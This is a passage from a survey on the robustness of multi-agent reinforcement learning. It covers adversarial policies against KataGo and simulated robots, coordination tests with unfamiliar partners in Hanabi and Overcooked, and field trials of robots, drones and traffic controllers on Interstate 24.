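The attack worked less well in other contests. In sumo wrestling an adversary that falls over loses at once, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of contests while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary did worse than normal opponents. The adversary also won much less often when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions it could use to mislead the victim. A four-legged robot may also be harder to topple.

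Training the runner further against the adversary cut that adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary, trained against the improved runner, then won at least as often as the first had before that training. But it won by lying down and tripping the runner, which suggests that the runner had become harder to confuse.

### Superhuman Go programs

The robots were not superhuman, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo trains by self-play and searches through possible continuations before each move. Search is measured in "visits", and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

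The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. They trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions. The adversaries used KataGo's network in their own search to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary took 20 GPU-days to train, about 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which let the adversary end the game while ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

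The researchers repeated the attack against the corrected program. Training the second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which is roughly six years on one graphics card and 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won every game against KataGo without search and 97% of games against ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

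A Go player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary let KataGo build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's small groups, then captured the ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing the small group first, but it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

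One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and used it without help from a computer to win over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people used the same strategy against several other leading Go programs. The adversary itself did less well against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

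### Three defences for Go programs

After the attack became public, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The adversary's win rate dropped close to zero against versions that used little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence on later versions of KataGo and also tested two other defences. For the second, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. KataGo's usual network combines small local patches of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged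 large rings.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
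| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first of these adversaries won with a new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not legally recapture. The others all won with some version of the ring.

The defences did help against attacks the programs had already encountered. After nine rounds, the defended KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier adversaries. The separate adversary, which won 81% of games at 512 visits, won only 4% at 4,096. But small changes in the ring's size, position or contents defeated KataGo again, although people find all the versions about equally easy to defend against.

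The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With equal search, the version from before the nine rounds won 66% of games against the final version. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, so adding many more rounds would take a lot of it.

The vision transformer's figure in the last column is high mostly because it includes the compute used to train the original attack on KataGo. In total, training the adversary took more than four times as much compute as training the transformer, but adapting the original attack took less than training the transformer. Even without adaptation, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

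This makes it unlikely that KataGo's type of network alone causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which an agent meets only opponents that share its misjudgements. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a network that mixes the two types. Tseng and colleagues call this network more robust but still vulnerable.

### Attacks and defences since 2025

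*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested adversaries that controlled neutral third parties in StarCraft battles. When the researchers retrained the victims against three of these adversaries, learning did not stabilise and the victims got worse at their normal task.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play agents in poker and other games against an adversary that could remove some of their available actions. In the larger versions of one poker game, choosing which actions to remove did up to 4.8 times as much damage as removing them at random, and longer training didn't help the agents recover. Ordinary players can't remove an opponent's actions, so the result is more relevant to faulty or sabotaged equipment than to clever opponents.

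There is also evidence that training against opponents helps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a policy trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all the policies trained in two-player games. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) found that retraining victims against one kind of adversary made them substantially more resilient to adversaries produced by other algorithms. This is compatible with the Go results, in which the defences made attacks harder but didn't stop them.

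The adversaries used in training limit how good this type of defence can be. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots to withstand attacks, warns that an adversary rewarded only for the victim's losses may stop improving, in which case the victim learns to resist only a weak attack. It rewards the adversary for causing safety failures as well. Reducing the computation needed to find attacks can also make them more varied. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that searches directly for situations an agent handles badly, without training an adversary.

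### Is a trained adversary a fair test?

An adversary can play millions of games against a victim that never learns from its losses, which no human opponent could do. Wang and colleagues also accept that KataGo must have weak spots, because Go is too complex to play perfectly. One could object that such an attack was bound to succeed eventually and has little bearing on ordinary play.

Losing to a trained opponent is not enough to show that an agent has a specific weakness, because the opponent may simply be better. Berner and colleagues trained a second Dota 2 program with about 20% of the computation used for OpenAI Five, and it beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. It was probably just a better player. The Go adversary beat KataGo without being a better player overall, since it lost to human amateurs who would have had no chance against KataGo. Wang and colleagues look for this kind of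 circular result as evidence of a specific weakness.

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't require perfect play. A program is "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could never take over during a game and consistently get a much better result. None of the defended Go programs met this standard, because an amateur can stop the ring attack almost every time. Tseng and colleagues also consider how much computation an attack needs. Anyone with as much computation as the developer can train an equal program and win half the games, so an attack is worrying when it wins more often with much less computation.

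Once a system is in open use, real attackers have the same advantages as a trained adversary. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a policy and then freeze it, so that further learning can't introduce new faults. Anyone with a copy can then practise against it for as long as they like. During OpenAI Five's four days of public play, people used Reddit and Discord to share what they found. In Go, only one group had to run the search for an attack, and a human expert could then use the result against programs he had no copy of.

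KataGo had been public since 2019, and many amateurs and professionals had played against it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used these weaknesses before. KataGo seldom if ever lost a game to the ring until someone went looking for it, which is reassuring about ordinary use. It also means that years of ordinary use are weak evidence that a system has no such weakness.

The objection is stronger when outsiders can't practise against the system or have nothing to gain by beating it, as with a closed fleet of warehouse robots. It is also stronger in cooperative tasks, where Gleave and colleagues note that even the best policy may be exploitable. Anyone can stand in the road to block a car that always stops for pedestrians, but few people would call that a fault in the car.

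A cooperative test therefore has to exclude plain sabotage. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) requires the adversary to act like a partner that could sensibly be trying to do well. In one game, a policy that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with such a partner. It had learned to pass other agents clockwise, and when its partner didn't do the same, each waited for the other to move aside.

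## Tests with unfamiliar partners and with people

Partners can fail to coordinate even when none is adversarial. An agent may rely on a *convention*, an arbitrary rule that works only if everyone follows it, such as driving on the left. Separate training runs often end in different conventions, a practical instance of the equilibrium selection problem.

### The cross-play matrix

Suppose a parcel waits in bay 1 or bay 2, with equal probability. One robot can see it and shows a red or a green light. Its partner sees only the light and drives to one of the bays. Both receive 1 if the partner picks the correct bay and 0 if it doesn't. In team A, red means bay 1. In team B, red means bay 2. These are the average rewards:

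| | Driver from team A | Driver from team B |
|---|---|---|
| **Signaller from team A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Signaller from team B** | 0 | 1 |

Both teams are perfect, and both mixed pairs fail every time. A mixed pair would do better to ignore the light and guess, which would earn 0.5 on average.

This table is a small cross-play matrix. To build a larger one, researchers train the same algorithm $S$ times and pair the first player from run $i$ with the second player from run $j$. The average return, $J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2)$, goes in row $i$ and column $j$. The diagonal holds the scores of agents with the partners they trained with, and its average is the self-play score. The average of all the other entries is the cross-play score:

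$$\overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2).$$

If the two averages are close, the agents work about as well with unfamiliar partners as with the partners they trained with. A large gap means they depend on conventions from their own training run.

The cross-play average can mislead when there are few runs. With 12 runs of the signalling game, six for each convention, 60 of the 132 off-diagonal entries are 1 and the other 72 are 0, so the cross-play score is 0.45, although no pair scores that. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, saw similar clusters in a real experiment and warn that researchers need enough runs to capture all of them.

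Larger games have many more conventions. With five bays and five colours of light there are 120 perfect codes, so two teams that each picked one at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of choosing the same one.

### Hanabi and Other-Play

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five stacks, one per colour, by playing cards in the right order, for at most 25 points. Three misplayed cards end the game. A player can give a hint that points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Because hints are scarce, a team gains a lot from a private code in which a hint conveys more than its literal meaning.

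In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds. They started from SAD, the best reinforcement learning method for Hanabi at the time. Some versions added the task of predicting whether each of the agent's own cards was safe to play or discard, and some added Other-Play, the paper's own method.

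| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The methods' self-play scores differ by 0.16 points and their cross-play scores by almost 20, so a researcher who looked only at self-play would have had no reason to prefer any of them. In one failed SAD pairing, an agent gave a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

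The extra task helped more than Other-Play did on its own, probably because it tied the agents' choices to facts about the cards. One bad run greatly lowered the cross-play score for the extra task alone, which rises from 17.65 to 21.09 without the worst of the twelve agents.

Hu and colleagues explain Other-Play with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive its reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, but two strangers who each choose one of the nine match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. If both choose the tenth because it is the only distinctive lever, they earn 0.9.

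Other-Play makes agents find such choices by relabelling the game at random during training. If $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, the method looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; E_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big].$$

In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 ways to permute the colours. Each agent sees a different permutation in each training game. A code in which red means "discard" therefore stops working, because the partner may see red as blue.

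Other-Play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries, and it removes only conventions that depend on them. One Other-Play agent still learned that a hint of *any* colour meant "play your fifth card", a convention that stays the same however the colours are permuted. The method also can't help in the signalling game, because swapping the two lights leaves that game unchanged, so every code is right half the time, no better than guessing.

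Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Teams with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% for teams with the self-play agent. Other-Play scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. This is a clear advantage for a small test, but the Other-Play agent still scored about eight points less with people than Other-Play agents scored with their training partners.

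The self-play agent in this test had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed. Good cross-play among runs of the same program therefore didn't carry over to people. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) found a similar drop in three-player Hanabi. Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 with agents from other runs and 12.18 with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players. The paper's own method, which starts from agents that use no conventions, had a much smaller gap between self-play and cross-play and did better with Clone Bot.

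### Overcooked with human partners

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a test based on the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small grid kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup on a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. The cooks can get in each other's way, and in some kitchens they score more by dividing the work.

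The researchers expected self-play to work worse here than in chess or Go. An agent that plans for a perfect opponent loses nothing if the opponent makes a mistake, but a partner's mistake can ruin a plan that depends on perfect cooperation. In their illustration, an agent expects 8 points from the best joint choice but gets 1 because its human partner chooses differently.

Researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained an agent to play with this human model, and compared it with agents trained by self-play and agents trained together in a small population. Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. On average, the agent trained with the human model earned significantly more than either of the other two.

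Self-play agents made obvious mistakes when paired with people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would go round in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only one of the two pots. While a person filled the other pot, the agent waited for that person to deliver soup from the first.

The advantage over self-play was smaller with people than with a simulated human partner. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which the simulated partner couldn't do. This counts in favour of using imperfect agents alongside people, as long as the people have time to adapt and early collisions do no harm.

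The analysis also left out 41 games. Some were incomplete, and in many others the person made little effort to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the difference from self-play was no longer significant (p = 0.06). Excluding them makes sense when measuring how well agents work with willing partners, but some users of a public product would also test its limits.

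### Tests for rare behaviour

A user study will probably miss rare behaviour. If a partner does something unusual in one game in a thousand, a study of 300 games has a 26% chance of including it. Over 100,000 games played with the released product, it will happen about 100 times.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, adapted unit testing from software engineering, where a test puts a program in a specific situation and checks for the correct response. They wrote tests for Overcooked using situations in which the right action is obvious to a person. In one, the partner has stopped moving, so the agent should take over the partner's tasks. In another, the agent should step aside because it is blocking a partner who is carrying soup. Each agent attempted each test 50 times from slightly different starting positions.

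None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-designed planning program scored 86% on tests of unusual kitchen states and 95% on most tests of unusual partners. On tests that required remembering what the partner had done, it scored 75%, although it had almost no memory. The trained agents' low scores therefore can't be due to impossible tests.

Average reward often did not match the unit test results. When Knott and colleagues started training games from positions that had come up in play between people, the agents passed more unit tests, but their average reward with simulated human partners stayed the same or fell. An engineer who chose agents by average reward alone would have discarded this improvement. The unit tests are limited too, because they cover only situations that somebody thought of. The researchers say that even a perfect score would not show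 that an agent is robust.

### Training with varied partners

One remedy for agents that rely too much on familiar partners is to train them with more partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) did this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play, so that the agents would reach different conventions. They saved a copy of each agent before training, about halfway through and at the end, which gave 96 partners of varied skill. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent to do well with all of them.

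The unskilled partners turned out to matter most. These are the average numbers of soups delivered per game with partners that the new agent had never met:

| Test partner | All 96 training partners | Only the 32 fully trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Program that imitates people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An agent trained only with experts has never had to deal with a partner who stands still or wanders about, as human beginners do.

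The researchers then paired their agents with 114 people, each of whom played 20 one-minute games. Pairs delivered more soups when the agent was trained by Fictitious Co-Play than when it was trained by self-play, in a population that trained together, or with an imitation of people. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the other three. One participant said that some partners seemed to know they had to move around people, while others got stuck until the person moved.

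This result shows that varied artificial partners can replace a small amount of human data in this game. It doesn't show that human data is useless, because the imitation program learned from half of five recorded games per kitchen, far less than Carroll and colleagues had used. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

More partners helped only up to a point. When the partner was the program that imitates people, average deliveries rose from 8.4 with four self-play agents in the first stage to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128. Strouse and colleagues expect that harder games may need an unrealistically large population. More variety can also make learning too difficult. In Knott and colleagues' experiments, populations of imitation programs improved the agents, but populations of much more varied hand-designed partners usually had no effect or made them worse.

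Another limit is that all of Strouse's partners learned to earn the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup, although onion soup earns more. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play still added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. Training partners only to maximise the official score does not encourage them to behave like that person. The paper proposes including partners with different preferences, including preferences that lower the official score.

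Choosing training partners for their differences can also help. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, which trains an agent on a deliberately varied set of conventions. In a user study in the ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi was the only method whose average score exceeded 3.25, the score people got with an expert human partner. The evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.045) and comes from one kitchen.

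### Training in varied kitchens

Each agent in these studies had learned only one kitchen, another weakness that tests with new partners in familiar kitchens couldn't reveal. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained on arbitrary kitchens might need more general ways of cooperating, even if it trained only with itself. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. The agent trained by self-play for three billion steps, in a new kitchen each time.

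It had never seen the five standard kitchens, but its cross-play scores in them were higher than those of agents that had trained there. In 100 other new kitchens, agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play or with E3T, the leading method for single kitchens, scored zero. These agents had learned sequences such as "go to the third square from the left and pick something up", which are useless once the onions move. Varying the kitchen during training makes such habits fail there too, so the agent has to attend to the task and to where its partner is.

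Eighty people then played with the agents, 40 in each of two kitchens. The agent trained on many kitchens scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, which had trained in the kitchens used for the test. But people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that following a person's lead lowers the score if the person has a poor plan. A designer must therefore decide whether to aim for a higher score or for a partner that people like working with.

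The researchers also trained copies of the agent for another 100 million steps, each in a single kitchen. This raised each copy's cross-play scores in that kitchen but lowered them in new ones. An engineer who adapts a general agent to one site should therefore test it again before moving it to another.

### Partners from other developers

Most cross-play tests pair agents trained with the same code, but agents from different companies would differ in many small programming choices. Wolski and colleagues tested whether such differences matter in Yokai, another cooperative game. They used Other-Play to train 176 agents with 22 versions of a program, varying eight programming details and the network design. They kept the 11 versions whose agents played well enough with copies of themselves. The cross-play score was 4.89 between runs of the same version and 4.85 between different versions, a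 difference well within the margin of error.

This supports the usual practice of testing across random seeds, at least for one game and one method. But one team wrote all the versions and every agent used Other-Play, whereas competing companies may not agree on a method.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term miscoordination for cases in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. It warns that developers test today's AI systems in isolation although these systems will soon interact, and its case studies include coordination failures in driving. Suppose that when two cars meet on a narrow road, cars from one maker always pull to their right and cars from another always pull to their left. Each maker's cars pass each other easily in its own tests, but on the road they end up face to face with the other maker's cars, even though only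 the partner has changed.

How often this happens depends on the mix of cars on the road. If the second maker has 5% of the cars and meetings are random, 9.5% of all meetings are between cars from different makers. But each of the second maker's cars would have 95% of its meetings, on average, with another maker's cars. A closed-track test with only the second maker's cars would have produced no failures.

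Two contests have tested agents with unfamiliar partners in a wider range of situations. DeepMind released Melting Pot as a set of tests in 2021, and it became a contest in 2023. It puts trained agents into groups with others they have never met, in games that include social dilemmas. The Concordia contest of 2024 applied the same idea to language-model agents in text-based scenarios. In these games, an agent that cooperates with everyone does well among cooperative strangers and badly among selfish ones, so it must also work out which kind of stranger it has met.

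### Why no training population covers every partner

Training with varied partners clearly helps an agent perform well with partners that resemble those in the training population. But the designer has to choose that population before knowing which partners the agent will meet. Other companies will release new agents later, and people will have preferences that nobody thought to include. The same problem arises when racing drones meet new opponents.

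Training against the worst possible partner doesn't solve this. Knott and colleagues point out that such a partner could block the serving hatch, which would leave the agent with no reward to learn from. Someone must decide which partners count as reasonable, and that judgement can be wrong in the same way a reward can.

A good average doesn't show that the population of partners was broad enough. Testers have to report results for each type of partner, but they can do that only for types they have thought of.

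People also change their behaviour in response to the agent. In the study by Carroll and colleagues, people learned to keep out of the way of stubborn agents. With an agent that always steps aside, they might learn to stop looking where they are going. Recordings made before the agent's release could not contain that behaviour, so developers have to keep testing the agent after release with its current partners.

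## Field trials with robots and vehicles

The sim-to-real gap can be wider for a team than for a single robot, because one robot's error also changes what the others observe and do.

### How small errors spread through a team

Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, describe a feedback loop in which other agents respond to one agent's error, and their responses change the conditions that agent faces. This is a reason to take the gap between training and deployment seriously, but it does not measure the gap.

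A bound from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, gives a sense of how much small errors could matter. Suppose the simulator and the real world start in the same state, the robots take the same joint action, and the two next states differ by at most $\epsilon$ on average. If $L$ is the most that the expected return can change per unit of difference in the state, then the expected returns in simulation and reality differ by at most

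$$\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, so a small error in one step can have up to 99 times the effect over a whole run. The state includes every robot, so their errors add up. If ten robots each end a step 1 cm from their simulated positions, $\epsilon$ is 10 cm. The actual loss may be far smaller than the bound, but the bound also assumes that all the robots act at the same moment, which real robots rarely do.

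One response is to specify a set of plausible environments and have the agents learn policies that do as well as possible in the worst of them. If the real environment is in the set, the agents' performance there can't fall below the worst-case value. Farhat and colleagues studied agents that must learn such policies from experience, without a simulator. They give an example in which every algorithm keeps losing reward at a constant rate, because the worst-case environment leads to states that never occur in the environment where the agents learn.

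They prove that, even without that problem, the total loss over $K$ episodes in some games must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{KA}$, where $A$ is the number of joint actions. Ignoring constants, ten robots with about 60 million joint actions could need six billion episodes to reduce the average loss to 0.1 per episode, which rules out learning on a warehouse floor in such cases.

### Robots that fall out of step

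Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, trace much of the gap between simulation and reality to timing. Their small wheeled robots lift blocks and folding ramps to build structures. In the training simulator, all the robots finish their actions at the same time. A real robot might need one second to move forward by one block from a standstill, less if it is already moving, and more if it has to turn. Some robots therefore haven't finished when the next step begins, so the same actions from the same starting point can lead to different situations.

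The researchers measured the effect in a second, slower simulator that reproduces the uneven timing. In one task, a team builds the letters "TPX". In the other, two teams compete to build a two-storey structure with only enough material for one, and an attempt succeeds if either team finishes. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Training method | Letters, training simulator | Letters, realistic simulator | Competition, training simulator | Competition, realistic simulator |
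|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97 | 47 | 73 | 43 |
| Random stops | 90 | 50 | 73 | 47 |
| Realistic starting states | 98 | 67 | 76 | 53 |
| Both changes | 99 | 77 | 72 | 67 |

For "random stops", the simulator replaced 30% of the robots' actions with standing still. For "realistic starting states", the researchers ran trained robots in the realistic simulator, saved 15 of the resulting situations, and retrained the robots from them. The robots could then practise recovering from states that the training simulator would never have produced.

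Each figure for the realistic simulator comes from 30 attempts, so the difference between 43% and 53% is only three attempts. Making both changes helped more clearly, but almost a quarter of the attempts at the letters and a third of the competitions still failed.

All the percentages come from simulators, although Zhao and colleagues call this a sim-to-real comparison. They also ran both tasks on physical robots and published a video. In the physical competition, a robot used a strategy learned in simulation: it drove into the other team's area and raised a block to stop that team from building. This shows that the strategy can transfer to physical robots, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

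Liu and colleagues measured success on only two physical robots. The robots had to reach their goals without colliding in four settings, including a maze and a gate wide enough for only one robot. The policy chose simple moves such as "ahead 20 cm", and a controller on each robot kept correcting its motion to carry them out. Before every step, each robot reported that it was ready, and one of them then gave the signal to move.

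They compared this with three existing methods, one that varies the simulator's physics during training and two that adapt to the physics as the robot moves. With those methods, a robot told to move 20 cm moved only 13 to 15 cm on average, and in the worst case the two robots finished an average of 11.5 steps apart, or about 2.3 seconds. With the new method a robot moved 19.4 cm. These are the failures in 40 runs per method, ten in each setting:

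| Method | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Varied physics | 9 | 17 |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 6 | 13 |
| Hybrid internal model | 7 | 13 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0 | 4 |

The improvement is large, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of accurate movement from that of synchronisation. Synchronisation also made the runs take longer, because the faster robot had to wait for the slower one at each step. In a fleet of fifty, all the robots would have to wait for the slowest. The test conditions were favourable, since the obstacles never moved and a motion-capture system supplied the robots' positions.

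### Drones that learned by racing each other

Training with several agents can also narrow the gap. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two drones to race each other in a simulator and then flew the policies on real 32-gram drones in an indoor arena. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate first, 5 for passing it second and 50 for completing a lap first, with small penalties for crashes and abrupt turns. Nothing rewarded speed directly. The researchers compared this "racing" policy with a "solo" policy, which was trained alone with the usual drone-racing reward for progress towards the next gate.

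The racing policy's average speed in the real world differed from its speed in simulation by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the solo policy. The racing policy also had substantially fewer real-world collisions and fewer crashes that ended a run. The researchers report that neither policy had any in simulation. Only the racing policy completed the real figure-of-eight track with obstacles.

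Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that the rival disturbs the drone during training, which prepares it for disturbances in the real world. They leave this for later work. Their speed comparison can't test this idea, because the two policies differed in reward as well as in whether they had a rival.

The drones then raced against opponents they had not trained with, three times per pairing. The racing policy beat the solo policy on the figure-of-eight track, but both ended with the same average win rate. The racing policy had drawn all three races against a much weaker opponent, which had been trained with a different reward and transferred poorly to the real drones. In two of them, the racing drone was clearly ahead but crashed because of the opponent's unusual flying. In the third, both drones crashed at the start as they rushed for the central gate.

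This resembles the simulated runner that fell over when it saw a contorted blocker, except that nobody had trained this opponent to cause crashes. Ranking the opponents by skill would not have predicted the problem. With three races per pairing, one different result changes a win rate by 33 percentage points, so the crashes are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it happens.

The drones also learned to block. In one real race, the leader took a wide line into a gate and forced its rival into the frame. The reward penalised a drone for its own crash but not for causing another's. That may be acceptable in a race, but anyone who adapted the method to delivery drones would have to change the reward.

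### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

On busy motorways, small changes in speed can grow into stop-and-go waves. In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and partners, tested whether a few automated cars could smooth these waves in live traffic near Nashville, Tennessee. The test ran for five days with 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*. Roads & Bridges' *I-24 Traffic Experiment Utilizes Technology to Study Traffic Jams* reports that 150 people drove them for 2,500 hours in total.

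The automation controlled only speed and following distance. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, explain that the cars did not communicate with each other. A central server planned target speeds from traffic data that were about three minutes old, and a controller in each car carried out the plan.

Jang and colleagues trained their controllers as single agents, so the test was not a field trial of MARL. In a one-lane simulator, the learning car followed a lead car that replayed a recorded journey. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper on controllers for the same motorway, describes the typical set-up, with 24 simulated human drivers behind the learning car. The car trained on 50-second extracts from four journeys and learned to absorb the leader's changes in speed, so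 that the drivers behind it used less energy.

Single-agent training suits this design. One car in 25 (4%) is automated, so most of the cars near it have human drivers, and it can help those behind it without knowing what the other automated cars are doing. Single-agent training also avoids non-stationarity, because the simulated drivers don't learn. The researchers also simulated eight such groups in a row to check how several automated cars worked together, but the controllers had not been trained in those conditions.

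According to Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page, the experiment demonstrated that automated cars making up about 5% of traffic can smooth stop-and-go waves. This is the project's own claim, and the size of the effect is hard to measure reliably. Traffic changes from day to day, so there is no identical rush hour without the cars for comparison, and five days give few chances to average out the differences. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* also notes that the cars used various control algorithms, so even a well-measured improvement in traffic would not show how much the learned controllers contributed.

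### Driving learned by self-play

The GIGAFLOW project took the opposite approach and trained many simulated cars together. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy that learned from 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving among copies of itself, without recordings of human drivers. It achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks, and in the project's own simulator it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

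Success on the benchmarks is evidence that the policy didn't rely only on conventions shared with its copies, a common weakness of self-play. However, the tests were all simulated, without a real car's cameras, brakes or tyres, or people reacting to a car they could see behaving oddly. The figure of 17.5 years therefore can't be used to estimate the policy's safety on a road.

### Speed limits set by 67 agents

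MARL has been in regular service on the same motorway. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that sets the speed limits on 67 electronic signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24. The system went live on 8 March 2024 and was still running when they reported on it that July. It chooses new limits every 30 seconds, day and night, and had made about 10 million decisions by the end of April 2024.

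Each sign is an agent, and all the agents share one policy. An agent observes the speed and density of traffic at its own position and at the next sign upstream, plus the limit chosen by the next sign downstream. It then picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. The reward penalises high limits in congestion, encourages a gradual slowdown before a queue, and favours higher limits when the road is clear.

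The researchers trained the policy with eight signs on a simulated seven-mile stretch where only 5% of drivers obeyed the limits, then tested it in simulation with 34 signs. Next they fed it live sensor data without letting it control anything, before finally connecting it to the real signs.

Four rules limit what the signs can show:

- A limit can't be more than 10 mph above the one at the next sign downstream, so drivers never face a sudden large drop.
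- If the policy picks 30, or picks 70 in dense traffic, a guard adjusts the limit towards the speed of the traffic, rounded up to the next ten.
- No sign can exceed the legal maximum for its stretch.
- If one sign shows a higher limit than both its neighbours, a guard lowers it to the smaller of the two. The sequence 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 30, 50.

The traffic centre's own software checks the limits again before posting them, and human operators monitor the road.

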